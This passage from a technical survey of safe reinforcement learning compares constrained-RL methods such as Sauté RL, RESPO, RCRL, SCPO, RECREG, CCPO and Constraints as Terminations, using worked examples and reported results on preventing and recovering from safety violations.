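As long as the remaining budget η is not negative, the agent receives its normal reward. When η falls below zero, a large penalty replaces the reward at every step. This makes the problem an ordinary MDP with no separate constraint, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can train the agent. Because the policy takes η as an input, one policy can also work for several budgets.

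The early-terminated MDP also tracks the total cost, but ends the run when the total exceeds the budget. Sauté RL lets the run continue, though this makes little difference to what the agent learns about recovering after it exceeds the budget. From then on, the penalty is the same inside and outside the unsafe state, so it gives the agent no reason to leave. The penalty does encourage the agent to leave while it is still within budget. For example, a car with two unsafe steps left can cross a narrow unsafe zone, but must get out within two steps.

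Discounting can undermine the limit. With d = 1 and γ = 0.99, the remaining budget grows to about 2.7 after 100 safe steps. After 459 safe steps it exceeds 100, the discounted cost of staying in a hazard zone forever. The car can then enter the zone and never leave without exceeding the limit. A designer who wants to limit the actual number of unsafe steps should set γ = 1 for the cost, so that η′ = η − c.

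An agent may also need to plan ahead to stay within its budget. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) calculates the smallest budget that allows the agent to act safely from each state. Ignoring discounting, a car that needs three more steps to leave a zone requires a budget of at least 3, so it should never reach that position with only 2 left, even if it has not yet overspent. Knowing these minimum budgets reduces the number of states the agent has to explore.

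*On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) applies the remaining budget to text generation. The state is the prompt and the text so far, each new token (a word or part of a word) is an action, and a safety cost reduces the budget as the text grows. The method uses a separate value estimate to guide the choice of tokens, so the language model needs no retraining. Its guarantee applies to the measured cost, so protection against harmful text depends on how well that cost identifies it.

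### Softer budgets

Requiring every run to stay within the budget can reduce the reward in a random environment. In the earlier example of the icy road, a skid causes five unsafe steps on 10% of trips. That averages 0.5 unsafe steps per trip, which meets an average budget of 1, but no policy that uses the icy road can keep every trip within that budget. The car has to take the dry road, for a reward of 80 instead of 90.

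In *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2024) keep the total cost in the state but use a milder penalty. A run within the budget has no penalty, and a run that exceeds it is penalized by λ times its total cost. Each further unsafe step adds another λ to the penalty, so the agent has a reason to leave the unsafe state even after the budget has run out. They prove that a large enough λ always yields a policy whose average cost is within the budget.

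The example has a budget of 4 and three routes. Two routes have a reward of 8 and a cost of 5, and the third has a reward of 3 and a cost of 3. The policy must take each route at least 10% of the time. An ordinary Lagrangian penalty applies to all three routes and makes the third preferable only when λ is above 2.5. The new penalty applies only to the two over-budget routes, so any λ above 1 is enough. Both methods then earn 4 on average. Sauté RL, without the 10% rule, always takes the third route and earns 3.

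This comparison is slightly unfair to Sauté RL, which meets a stricter requirement. If only the average cost matters, the best policy takes the high-cost routes half the time, for an average cost of 4 and a reward of 5.5. Neither penalty makes that mixture the unique best policy.

*Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026), which deals with learning from recorded data, adapts the remaining budget to an average limit. Its update compares what the agent expected to pay with what it expects after seeing the outcome:

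η′ = V_C(s′) + (η − Q_C(s, a))/γ

Q_C is the expected future cost before the outcome, and V_C is the expected future cost from the new state. On the icy road with a budget of 1 and γ = 1, Q_C is 0.5, so the car has 0.5 to spare. After a skid, its expected future cost is 5, so its budget becomes 5 + 0.5 = 5.5. Without a skid, its budget becomes 0.5. The average budget is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, the same as the original. A skid therefore doesn't use up the budget, but the cost of a single trip can far exceed 1. When nothing is random, the update reduces to Sauté RL's.

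### Why the best action depends on the past

In an ordinary MDP, the current state contains everything the agent needs to choose well. With a limit on the whole run, the agent may also need to know how many unsafe steps it has already taken. Suppose a car has a budget of 2 unsafe steps and reaches a fork. The shortcut has 2 unsafe steps and a return of 100, and the detour has none and a return of 80. On 10% of trips, the car has already skidded through a hazard zone for one step. It should take the detour on those trips and the shortcut on the rest, for an average return of 98. A policy that depends only on the car's position must always take the detour, for a return of 80, because choosing the shortcut even occasionally at random would put some trips over budget. Castellano and colleagues point out more generally that policies without memory of past unsafe steps are not sufficient for constraints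 that must hold with probability 1.

Misra, Wisniewski and Kallesøe (2023), in *On Bellman's principle of optimality and Reinforcement learning*, discuss a related problem with risk limits. Bellman's principle states that, after any first decision, the remaining decisions of an optimal policy must be optimal for the state that results. Most reinforcement learning algorithms rely on it. Misra and colleagues describe a counterexample by Haviv in which the risk limit is 0.125 and the process starts in state i:

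- With probability 0.5, it takes a path with a risk of 0.2 and no further choices.
- With probability 0.5, it reaches state j, where action a has a risk of 0.05 and costs 20, and action b has a risk of 0.1 and costs 10.

If the process starts in i, choosing a in j gives a total risk of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125, which just meets the limit, while choosing b gives 0.15, which exceeds it. If the process starts in j, the risk of b is 0.1, so b is allowed and has a lower cost than a. The best action in j therefore depends on where the process started.

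Misra and colleagues restore Bellman's principle by giving each state its own multiplier, and their method then selects b from both starting points. By their figures, a run from i then has a risk of 0.15, which exceeds the original limit. Carrying a risk allowance forward avoids this. An agent that starts in i with an allowance of 0.125 must reserve 0.1 for the other path. The path to j has a probability of 0.5, so the remaining 0.025 gives the agent an allowance of 0.05 in j, and it chooses a.

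Without memory, learning may also fail to converge. *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki, 2021) gives an example in which an agent can go left or right each time it visits a certain state. The agent loses 1 at every step until it reaches a failure state or a goal, and its risk limit is 0.85. Going left usually ends the episode sooner, often by failure, so it has the higher return.

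| Behavior | Risk | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0.59 | −2.99 |
| Left once, then always right | 0.82 | −1.85 |
| Always left | 0.89 | −1.59 |

An agent that currently goes right estimates the risk of going left as 0.82, which is allowed, so it switches. But it now goes left on every visit, which raises its risk to 0.89, over the limit. It switches back, estimates 0.82 again, and repeats the cycle forever. Lee and colleagues stop the cycle by permanently excluding any action whose risk has once exceeded the limit, which leaves the agent always going right. They wanted a policy that always takes the same action in a given state, because it is easier to explain. An agent that could remember whether it had already gone left would get a better return, −1.85, and stay within the risk limit.

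### Which formulations convert into which

The survey by Wachi and colleagues compares seven common constraints. One constraint converts into another if both allow exactly the same policies. A constraint is a conservative approximation of another if every policy it allows also satisfies the other.

| Original constraint | Related constraint | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of unsafe steps at most d | Expected total cost at most d | Converts, with a cost of 1 per unsafe step |
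| Expected total cost at most d | Expected cost at each step below a limit that can change over time | Converts, using the expected remaining budget as the limit |
| Risk at most ω | Expected number of unsafe steps at most ω | Conservative approximation, without discounting |
| Total cost at most d in every run | Cost at each step of every run below a limit that can change | Converts, using the remaining budget η as the limit |
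| Cost at each step of every run below a fixed limit | Cost at each step of every run below a limit that can change | Special case |

The conversions to limits at each step follow from the recurrence for η. The total cost stays within d exactly when no single cost exceeds the budget remaining at that step. Wachi and colleagues consider limits at each step promising because they are easier to handle than limits on totals, both in theory and in practice.

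The conversion does not remove the need for memory, because in the every-run case the limit at each step depends on the cost the run has already accumulated, and the agent has to track that cost. In the average case, the limit depends on the policy itself, so a designer cannot write down the limits before training. The survey gives only an approximation for risk, but risk converts exactly into an expected total cost once the state includes the bit b.

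## From 2023: policies that return to safety after a violation

If an agent incurs a cost only the first time it enters an unsafe state, the constraint gives it no reason to leave. RESPO, a method published in 2023, instead gives the agent a separate objective for states where it can no longer avoid a violation. The agent therefore has to recognize these states, which can still look safe.

### Safe now and safe from now on

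A state can satisfy the constraint now even though no policy can keep satisfying it from there, as with Hans and colleagues' gas turbine. Such a state is in the safe set but outside the feasible set.

A car approaching a wall shows the difference. With speed v and maximum deceleration b, it needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. At 20 m/s and a deceleration of 8 m/s², that is 400/16 = 25 meters. At that speed, a car 30 meters from the wall is in both sets. A car 20 meters from the wall is in the safe set, because it hasn't hit anything, but not in the feasible set. Even if it brakes fully, it will hit the wall 1.4 seconds later at about 9 m/s.

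If the wall were instead a hazard zone that the car could drive through, a car 20 meters away still couldn't avoid entering it, so its state would still be outside the feasible set. But the car would stop 5 meters inside the zone and could then reverse out.

| Situation | Safe now | Feasible | Can reach the feasible set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m from a wall at 20 m/s | Yes | Yes | Already there |
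| 20 m from a wall at 20 m/s | Yes | No | No, the car will crash |
| 20 m from a hazard zone at 20 m/s | Yes | No | Yes, after a violation |
| Stopped 5 m inside a hazard zone | No | No | Yes |

The last two rows are the cases where recovery matters. Moldovan and Abbeel defined safety as the ability to return to a home state, but here the agent has to return to a state from which it can stay safe.

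### Limiting the worst future violation

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022) used the feasible set to train a policy in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. They objected that a limit on total cost spreads a moment of danger over the whole run, although a car, for example, has to keep its distance from others at every moment. Their method, RCRL, instead limits the worst future violation.

Let h(s) measure the violation in state s, with positive values for unsafe states and zero or negative values for safe ones. The safety value of a state is the largest h from now on:

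V_h(s) = max{h(s), V_h(s′)}

The agent can learn V_h by bootstrapping, using a maximum instead of the usual sum. In the example below, h is the car's depth in meters inside a hazard zone, and the car stays 1 meter outside the zone after the last step.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h | −20 | −4 | 4 | 5 | 2 | −1 |
| V_h | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 | −1 |

A policy's feasible set consists of the states where V_h is at most zero. The largest feasible set contains every state from which at least one policy can avoid all violations. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of this approach, explains that researchers look for the largest set hoping to make agents less overcautious. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) still uses the same definitions.

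RCRL maximizes reward subject to V_h ≤ 0 when the agent starts inside the largest feasible set, and ignores reward and minimizes V_h when it starts outside. Because the set's boundary is unknown in advance, the algorithm learns a separate Lagrange multiplier for each state. The multiplier rises to its cap in states where no policy can satisfy the constraint, so safety outweighs reward there.

In one test, a simulated quadrotor had to follow a circle while keeping its altitude between 0.5 and 1.5. RCRL learned to avoid violations and track the circle closely within those limits. With a more conservative method, the quadrotor also avoided violations but flew only horizontally. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that RCRL causes more violations early in training because it explores the boundary of the feasible set.

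RCRL prevents violations where it can and limits their severity elsewhere, but it doesn't ensure a return to safety. For a car 5 meters inside the unsafe zone, V_h is 5 whether the car leaves at once or stays at that depth forever, so minimizing V_h only discourages it from going deeper.

### RESPO's two objectives

Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, introduced RESPO to fix this problem and to handle random environments, which RCRL's theory excludes. They begin with φ(s), the probability that the agent is in an unsafe state now or will enter one later:

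- if s is unsafe, φ(s) = 1
- if s is safe, φ(s) is the average of φ(s′) over the possible next states

Suppose a car has a 10% chance of skidding into a hazard zone at the next step, and otherwise reaches a state where φ = 0.05. The current state then has φ = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145. The calculation stops at the first violation, as in Geibel and Wysotzki's construction, but the episode continues.

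Let φ*(s) be this probability under a safest policy, meaning one with the lowest discounted total cost. Let V be the expected return and V_c the expected discounted cost. RESPO maximizes the average, over starting states, of:

(1 − φ*)V − φ*V_c

In a deterministic environment, φ* is either 0 or 1, which gives two separate problems:

- If φ* = 0, the agent can avoid all violations. It maximizes reward subject to V_c = 0.
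- If φ* = 1, a violation has happened or is unavoidable. The agent ignores reward and minimizes V_c.

Inside a hazard zone φ* is always 1, so the car stops pursuing its task until it is back in the feasible set. V_c is a sum, so each further step in the zone increases it. With γ = 0.99 and a cost of 1 per unsafe step, V_c is about 3 if the car leaves after three steps and 100 if it never leaves.

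In a random environment, φ* can lie between 0 and 1, and RESPO mixes the two objectives. With a learned estimate p of φ* and a multiplier λ, the training objective to be minimized is:

(1 − p)(−V + λV_c) + pV_c

Dividing by 1 − p gives a penalty of λ + p/(1 − p), in units of reward, for each unit of cost. If λ = 2, the penalty is 2 when p = 0, 3 when p = 0.5 and 11 when p = 0.9. An ordinary Lagrangian method would apply a penalty of 2 in every state.

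### When the agent is guaranteed to return

Ganai and colleagues proved that RESPO's optimal policy returns to the feasible set whenever some policy can do so in a finite number of steps. The proof assumes a deterministic environment, an infinite horizon and a discount factor close enough to 1.

Returning to the feasible set takes a limited number of unsafe steps, so its total cost is finite even without discounting. An agent that never returns keeps violating the constraint, because if the violations stopped, it would be in the feasible set. As the discount factor γ approaches 1, the cost of never returning grows without limit and eventually exceeds the cost of returning.

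The condition on γ matters when the agent could continue with rare violations instead of returning to safety. Suppose a robot can either spend ten steps crossing a hazard zone to reach a place where it can stay safe, or remain on a route that takes it through a hazard for one step in every 50.

| Discount factor | Cost of crossing once | Cost of staying on the route |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 9.5 | 1.5 |
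| 0.999 | 9.9 | 19.5 |

With γ = 0.99, the robot never moves to the safe place, although without discounting, staying would accumulate more cost than the route after about 500 steps. Ganai and colleagues used γ = 0.99 in their experiments, so the theorem would not guarantee a return in a case like this. This problem does not arise for a car that would otherwise sit in a hazard zone forever, because leaving only removes later costs from the sum.

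They also proved that the learning algorithm converges to a locally optimal policy in finite environments, including random ones, but this does not guarantee a return to safety. The proof requires the estimate of φ* to adapt more slowly than the policy and faster than the multiplier. In tests, changing that estimate's learning rate by a factor of 10 in either direction cut the reward by around half, and changing it by a factor of 100 left almost no reward.

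### How well RESPO worked

The clearest test of recovery uses a point moving along a line. Its acceleration is at most 0.5 in either direction, and its position and velocity must both stay between −5 and 5. A point at position 0 with velocity 3, for example, needs 9 units of distance to stop, so it will overshoot the position limit by 4 and spend at least 8 units of time outside it.

From a starting state that was safe but not feasible, RESPO returned the agent to the feasible set and RCRL did not. The setup favored RESPO, because every violation had a cost of 1, regardless of its size. The worst violation from that state was therefore 1 whatever the agent did, which left RCRL nothing to improve. A cost that grew with the size of the violation would at least have given RCRL an incentive to limit the overshoot.

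Ganai and colleagues also compared RESPO with seven other safe methods and plain PPO in six larger environments, with five training runs per method. Some of the main results were:

- In Safety Gym's Button task with the point robot, RCRL earned slightly more reward than RESPO but had over three times as many violations.
- In a running task with a simulated cheetah, RESPO had no violations and the highest reward of the safe methods.
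- In a task where a drone flies in a circle, PPO-Lagrangian earned the most reward among the safe methods but had a much higher cost than RESPO, which had almost no violations.
- In the car's Goal task, RESPO earned the most reward of the safe methods but did not eliminate violations.

Two further tests examined parts of the method separately. RESPO had very high costs when it minimized the worst violation instead of the total. PPO-Lagrangian with a budget of zero had few violations but earned almost no reward. RESPO therefore needed both φ* and the sum of costs. These tests measured total cost rather than how often or how quickly agents returned to safety, so the evidence for recovery comes mainly from the moving point.

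RESPO can also rank constraints. Two simulated drones had to pass through a tunnel without hitting the walls, while keeping at least 0.5 meters apart. Avoiding the walls had priority, and the drones briefly came within 0.5 meters of each other to do so. Ending the episode at that moment would have ruled out this solution.

### Counting violations at every step

Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, studied how many violations an agent must cause while it learns to avoid them. Each state has a cost c between 0 and 1, and it is unsafe if c is above a threshold τ. The violation at a step is:

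max{c − τ, 0}

Taking the positive part before adding prevents safe steps from canceling unsafe ones, both within an episode and across episodes. Suppose τ = 0.5 and the costs in a four-step episode are 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. The differences from τ add up to −0.4 − 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 0, even though two steps exceeded τ. Their positive parts add up to 0.8.

To avoid violations, the agent must also avoid potentially unsafe states, from which no action rules out a later violation. Xiong and colleagues find them by working backward from the last step, H:

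1. At step H, the set U_H contains the unsafe states.
2. At each earlier step h, the set U_h contains everything in U_{h+1}, plus every state where each action has some chance of leading into U_{h+1}.

Suppose a car's speed is the number of cells it moves per step, and braking lowers the speed by 1 after each move. With 0 cells left before the wall and a speed of 1, the car will hit the wall on its next move. A car with 2 cells left and a speed of 2 reaches that state after one step even if it brakes, and a car with 5 cells left and a speed of 3 reaches it after two. With 6 cells left and a speed of 3, a car that keeps braking stops just before the wall.

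Any positive probability counts, so a one-in-a-million chance of brake failure makes a state potentially unsafe. Xiong and colleagues assume that the starting state is not potentially unsafe, so some policy can avoid every violation.

Their algorithm, SUCBVI, starts by treating all states and actions as safe and corrects this as it observes costs and transitions. The table gives its guarantees without constant and logarithmic factors. S is the number of states, A the number of actions and T the total number of training steps. Regret here compares the agent with the best policy that has no violations.

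| | Upper limit for SUCBVI | Lower limit for other algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Total violation | √(ST) + S²AH² | √(ST), if regret is low in every environment |
| Regret | √(H²SAT) | √(HST), if total violation grows more slowly than T |

The lower limits apply to the worst environment for each algorithm. (The paper's abstract has H³ instead of H² in the upper limit on regret.) The √(ST) term means that 100 times as much training causes only 10 times as much violation. If every unsafe state exceeds the threshold by at least g, the limit on total violation becomes S/g + S²AH², which hardly grows with T.

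The other term arises because each newly discovered transition can spoil the rest of an episode. With 100 states, 4 actions and 50 steps per episode, it is 100 million. The violation at each step is at most 1, so if the omitted factors are close to 1, the guarantee is uninformative until training exceeds 100 million steps.

SUCBVI learns to prevent violations but not to recover from them. In states it estimates to be potentially unsafe, including unsafe ones, it chooses the action with the highest expected reward, regardless of safety. A car in a hazard zone would therefore leave only if its task required it to.

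### Limiting the largest cost in a run

In *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the constrained quantity is the average, over runs, of the largest cost in each run. The method, SCPO, turns this maximum into a sum. It adds the largest cost so far, M, to the state and counts only increases:

D = max{c − M, 0}

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
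| Cost c | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Increase D | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The increases add up to 0.5, the largest cost. If the car stayed at a cost of 0.5 for another 200 steps, the ordinary total would rise by 100 but the maximum wouldn't change. With a cost of 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere, D equals the first-entry cost. SCPO is therefore a method for preventing violations, or at least severe ones, and it has the same weakness as RCRL after the cost has peaked.

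The policy update adapts CPO's method of small steps. Zhao and colleagues proved that each update keeps the expected maximum cost within the limit, if the agent can solve the update problem exactly. A limit of 0.1 would still allow one run in five to reach a cost of 0.5. Zhao and colleagues used a limit of zero in their experiments. A policy that met this limit would have no violations, so how long violations last would not matter.

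SCPO came close to zero cost in most of the reported tests, including navigation with a simulated ant and a two-legged walker. With a humanoid robot, SCPO had the lowest cost per step of all the methods but a higher cost per episode than several of them, because its policy took more cautious routes around hazards, which made episodes longer. To illustrate, a cost of 0.01 per step over 1,000 steps adds up to 10, while 0.02 per step over 400 steps adds up to 8.

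### Shielding with a backup policy

The methods above train a single policy. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, instead use a shield, which replaces the task policy's risky actions with those of a backup policy, as in Recovery RL. They train the backup to minimize the probability of ever breaking a safety rule. The shield allows an action at step t if:

risk of taking the action and then following the backup < ε_t

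The per-step limits ε_t must sum to at most ε, the risk limit for the whole run. With ε = 0.05 and 1,000 steps, an equal division allows a risk of only 0.00005 per step, which Goodall and Belardinelli consider too conservative. They also describe a version that carries unused risk forward.

The safety theorem holds for any task policy, but it assumes that the backup's risk is within ε from every starting state. RECREG can meet this condition from the start of training if the environment's dynamics are known, because it can then calculate the safest backup in advance. Otherwise it has to learn the backup or the risk estimates, and the guarantee depends on how accurately it learns them.

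Recovery RL's shield estimates risk under the combined behavior of the method's two policies. RECREG's estimate assumes that the backup takes over after the proposed action, so the shield doesn't block an action if the backup could keep the agent safe afterward. RECREG also gives blocked actions a value of zero when it trains the task policy. As with termination, a value of zero discourages an action only if the alternatives have positive values, and the convergence proof assumes that rewards are never negative.

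Goodall and Belardinelli compared RECREG with ProbShield, another shield that knows the environment's dynamics.

| Task | Required probability of safety | RECREG: safety, return | ProbShield: safety, return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | 0.951, −21.4 | 0.990, −26.0 |
| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.000, 1.00 | 0.978, 0.93 |
| Colour bomb | 0.99 | 0.997, 26.3 | 0.985, 19.0 |
| Mini Pacman | 0.99 | 0.997, 0.995 | 0.993, 0.966 |

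RECREG earned more reward in all four tasks. It fell slightly short of the required safety in media streaming, but the gap was within the reported margin of error.

RECREG prevents violations, but like a first-entry cost, it gives the backup no incentive to leave an unsafe state once the agent has broken a rule. The rules can include time limits, though. In the video game Seaquest, one rule required a submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. A designer could similarly allow a car up to 30 consecutive steps in a hazard zone. Only a longer stay would then count as a violation, so the backup would learn to get the car out in time.

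### Improving reward and safety in the same update

*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) addresses policy changes that may increase risk as well as reward. Optimizing a weighted sum of the two objectives can then improve one at the expense of the other.

Their measure of risk, F, uses a graded danger signal u, which is 0 in safe states and approaches 1 as a violation gets worse:

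F(s) = u(s) + (1 − u(s)) γ F(s′)

Recovery RL's critic has the same form but uses only 0 or 1 for the current state. With a graded signal, later violations still add to F. Ignoring discounting, one step at u = 0.5 gives F = 0.5, and three such steps give 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.875. Each extra step in the unsafe state adds less than the one before, and F never exceeds 1.

The algorithm, CCPO, finds the direction of change in the policy that most increases reward and the direction that most reduces F. If they conflict, it removes from each the part that opposes the other, then combines the remainders.

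For example, suppose the policy has two parameters, the reward direction is (1, 0), and the safety direction is (−1, 1). Moving along their sum, (0, 1), makes no immediate progress on reward. After the correction, the directions are (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), and CCPO's weighted combination is about (0.29, 0.71). A small step in that direction improves both objectives.

Hao and colleagues proved that each such update increases reward and reduces risk if the environment is deterministic, the objectives are smooth, the step is small enough and the agent knows both directions exactly. They also proved that risk gets close to its minimum after a finite number of training updates. Both results concern how the policy improves during training, not how an agent leaves an unsafe state within an episode.

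One test was an emergency-braking task like the wall example. CCPO stopped in time from all 15 starting states, at an average cost 1.05% above the optimum. CPO also stopped in time, but its cost was 39.44% above the optimum. PPO-Lagrangian and two other methods hit the obstacle from at least one starting state.

They also ran Safety-Gymnasium's Goal task with four robots. The table gives the episode violation rate, then the return. Feasible region iteration is an earlier method that gradually expands its estimate of the feasible set.

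| Method | Point | Car | Doggo | Racecar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCPO | 4.9%, 23.7 | 0.5%, 28.6 | 0.3%, 25.1 | 4.5%, 13.9 |
| CPO | 50.2%, 22.4 | 46.9%, 12.7 | 4.8%, 25.7 | 26.1%, 17.7 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 46.5%, 19.3 | 48.5%, 25.8 | 3.3%, 21.9 | 17.6%, 3.3 |
| Feasible region iteration | 4.8%, 18.1 | 6.6%, 30.7 | 8.3%, 10.1 | 83.6%, 25.9 |

CCPO had the lowest violation rate with three of the robots and nearly the lowest with the fourth. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian limit total cost, so they can have a high violation rate without exceeding their limits.

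CCPO mainly prevents violations. Hao and colleagues point out that it multiplies its safety signal by 1 − u in an unsafe state. At u = 0.9, the signal is a tenth as strong as in a safe state, so the agent learns least about recovery where the violation is worst.

### What each method needs for recovery

| Method | Prevents violations | Repairs violations | Backup policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCRL | Yes, from feasible states | No, but limits their severity | None |
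| RESPO | Yes, from feasible states | Yes, if a way back exists and γ is high enough | None, one policy does both |
| SUCBVI | Increasingly, as it learns | No | None, but some violation-free policy must exist |
| SCPO | Limits the expected worst cost | No | None |
| RECREG | Up to the risk limit | No, except within a rule's time limit | Must meet the risk limit from every starting state |
| CCPO | Reduces risk | Only weakly | None |

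A backup policy is therefore not enough for recovery. RECREG's backup can keep a car out of a hazard zone, but if the car skids in anyway, the backup's training objective does not favor driving it out. A designer could train the backup to minimize total discounted cost, as RESPO does outside the feasible set, so that the objective would still favor returning to safety after a violation.

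## From 2024: violations that reduce future reward while the episode continues

Partial termination is a simpler way to make an agent leave an unsafe state than RESPO, which needs a separate objective for unsafe states, or a shield, which needs a second policy. Each violation cuts the agent's future reward by a fraction, and the episode continues. Every further step in the unsafe state causes another cut, so the agent earns more if it leaves sooner.

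### Constraints as Terminations

Designers of walking robots often discourage high motor torque, hard footfalls and other unwanted behavior with a dozen or so reward terms, each with a weight to tune. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, wanted to state such limits in physical units instead, such as a maximum torque of 3 newton-meters (Nm). Their method, Constraints as Terminations (CaT), calculates a termination probability δ at every step:

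δ = the largest value, over all constraints i, of pᵢ × min(cᵢ/mᵢ, 1)

- cᵢ is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit i, or 0 if it is within the limit.
- mᵢ is a running average of the largest excess in each recent batch of training data.
- pᵢ is a cap between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses.

Suppose a motor applies 4 Nm, which is 1 Nm over its limit, the largest recent excess is 2 Nm, and the cap is 0.25. Then δ = 0.25 × 1/2 = 0.125. If the robot improves and the largest recent excess falls to 1 Nm, the same violation gives δ = 0.25. The incentive to obey the limit therefore doesn't weaken as violations get smaller.

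Despite its name, δ does not end anything at random. The learner applies the average effect of a random ending by scaling its target:

(1 − δ)(r + γV(s′))

The target is the ordinary one when δ = 0 and zero when δ = 1, just as it is when the early-terminated MDP ends an episode with no termination reward. CaT does not reset the simulator after a violation, so the robot keeps moving and the agent keeps collecting data. The change to PPO takes a few lines of code and needs no separate network to estimate costs.

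The cap separates hard constraints from soft ones. Chane-Sane and colleagues set it to 1 for collisions of the robot's body or knees and for excessive force on a foot. For all other limits, they raised it from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, so a soft violation removes at most 25% of the value.

### What leaving an unsafe state is worth

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 at every step, safe or not, and γ = 0.99. Staying safe forever is worth 100. If δ = 0.1 in the unsafe state, one violation followed by safety is worth:

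0.9 × (1 + 0.99 × 100) = 90

If the agent never leaves, its value V must satisfy V = 0.9 × (1 + 0.99V), which gives 0.9/0.109, or about 8.3.

| Unsafe steps before returning to safety | Value with δ = 0.1 | Value with δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 0 |
| 3 | 73 | 0 |
| 10 | 37 | 0 |
| Never returns | 8.3 | 0 |

With δ = 1, an agent in the unsafe state gets zero whatever it does, so it learns nothing about leaving. With δ = 0.1, leaving after one step is worth almost 11 times as much as staying.

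The incentive to leave an unsafe state also persists after repeated violations. An agent that has spent ten steps in a hazard zone has lost much of its return, but that loss scales all its remaining options equally, so leaving is still the best choice. With a first-entry cost, violations after the first add no penalty.

As with ordinary termination, this method depends on positive rewards. If the reward were −1 at every step, staying safe would have a value of −100 and permanent violation a value of −8.3. Chane-Sane and colleagues therefore assume that rewards are never negative. A designer can ensure this by adding a constant to any reward with a known minimum.

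### Results on a four-legged robot

Chane-Sane and colleagues tested CaT with more than 60 constraint terms on Solo-12, a light four-legged robot. They first compared methods in simulation on flat ground, with four training runs per method. N-P3O is a constrained version of PPO that adds penalties for violations.

| Method | Total reward | Time above the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| CaT | 682.9 | 0.5% |
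| N-P3O | 593.2 | 8% |
| CaT with every constraint hard | 0 | Not applicable |
| Early termination at any violation | 0 | Not applicable |

The last two methods learned nothing. Chane-Sane and colleagues suggest that an untrained robot always violates some constraint, so with early termination it never receives a useful signal. Early termination had worked in Sun and colleagues' tests, but those tasks had far fewer constraints.

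The policies then ran on the physical robot, which had to cross stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as its body. It succeeded in 79.4% of attempts and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. Another version treated following the commanded speed as a constraint instead of rewarding it. It succeeded more often (90.6%) but also exceeded the torque limit more often (1.7%).

On rough ground, CaT normally switches off its style constraints, such as keeping the body level. When Chane-Sane and colleagues left them on everywhere, the success rate fell to 34.4%, because a robot has to tilt its body to climb.

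### Violations that are worth keeping

Partial termination makes unsafe actions less valuable but does not forbid them, so the best policy may keep some violations. In the example above, a single violation at δ = 0.1 is worthwhile if it brings more than about 11.1 units of extra reward, since 0.9 × 111.1 ≈ 100. A slight violation with δ = 0.001 is worth continuing forever if it raises the reward at each step by just over 10%.

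Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (October 2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, describe soft constraints in CaT as strong preferences, not guarantees. In their simulation, a four-legged robot walks over lunar terrain and has 10 seconds to move a gripper on its arm to a target up to 2.5 meters away. Its speed limit is 0.25 meters per second, so it can reach the farthest targets only by moving at the limit the whole time. The trained robot exceeded the limit 11.58% of the time.

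The table compares this policy with one trained under hard constraints alone. Each figure is the share of time above the limit, averaged over 5,000 episodes on easy terrain.

| Limit | All constraints | Hard constraints only |
|---|---|---|
| Knee torque | 0.006% | 13.92% |
| Leg joint speed | 0% | 4.89% |
| Body speed | 11.58% | 22.66% |
| Distance of leg joints from their normal position | 6.45% | 38.60% |
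| Foot slipping | 2.52% | 4.27% |

The policy trained with all constraints never violated the three hard ones, which prohibited falling, hitting anything with a part other than the feet, and exceeding the limit on foot force. The gripper ended an average of 3.22 cm from its target. The percentages don't show how far the robot went over each limit.

Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues say that any violation of a hard constraint removes all later reward. But under the formula for δ, this happens only when the excess reaches mᵢ. A violation half that size gives δ = 0.5, so the agent keeps some incentive to recover.

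Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues also point out that CaT weakens any penalty included in the reward. If the reward function subtracts 2 for high power use, the penalty falls to 1.5 during a violation with δ = 0.25 and disappears with δ = 1. High torque raises both power use and δ, so the penalty shrinks just when the robot breaks its torque limit. A violation still lowers the return as long as the total reward and future value are positive, but the penalty no longer works as intended. The researchers therefore replaced each penalty with a positive reward for the desired behavior, such as low power use.

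### A limit that one phase can dilute

In *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, a second paper from October 2026, Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues found a problem in how CaT scales violations. They simulated a spacecraft that approaches tumbling debris, presses on it from both sides with two arms and stops its rotation. They preferred CaT to a cumulative budget because a budget would let the spacecraft press too hard on impact and make up for it later.

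The spacecraft should move at no more than 0.01 meters per second while it presses on the debris, but it approaches at about 0.1. If the limit always applies, the approach exceeds it by 0.09, which sets the scale mᵢ. A later drift that exceeds the limit by 0.01 during capture then has almost no effect:

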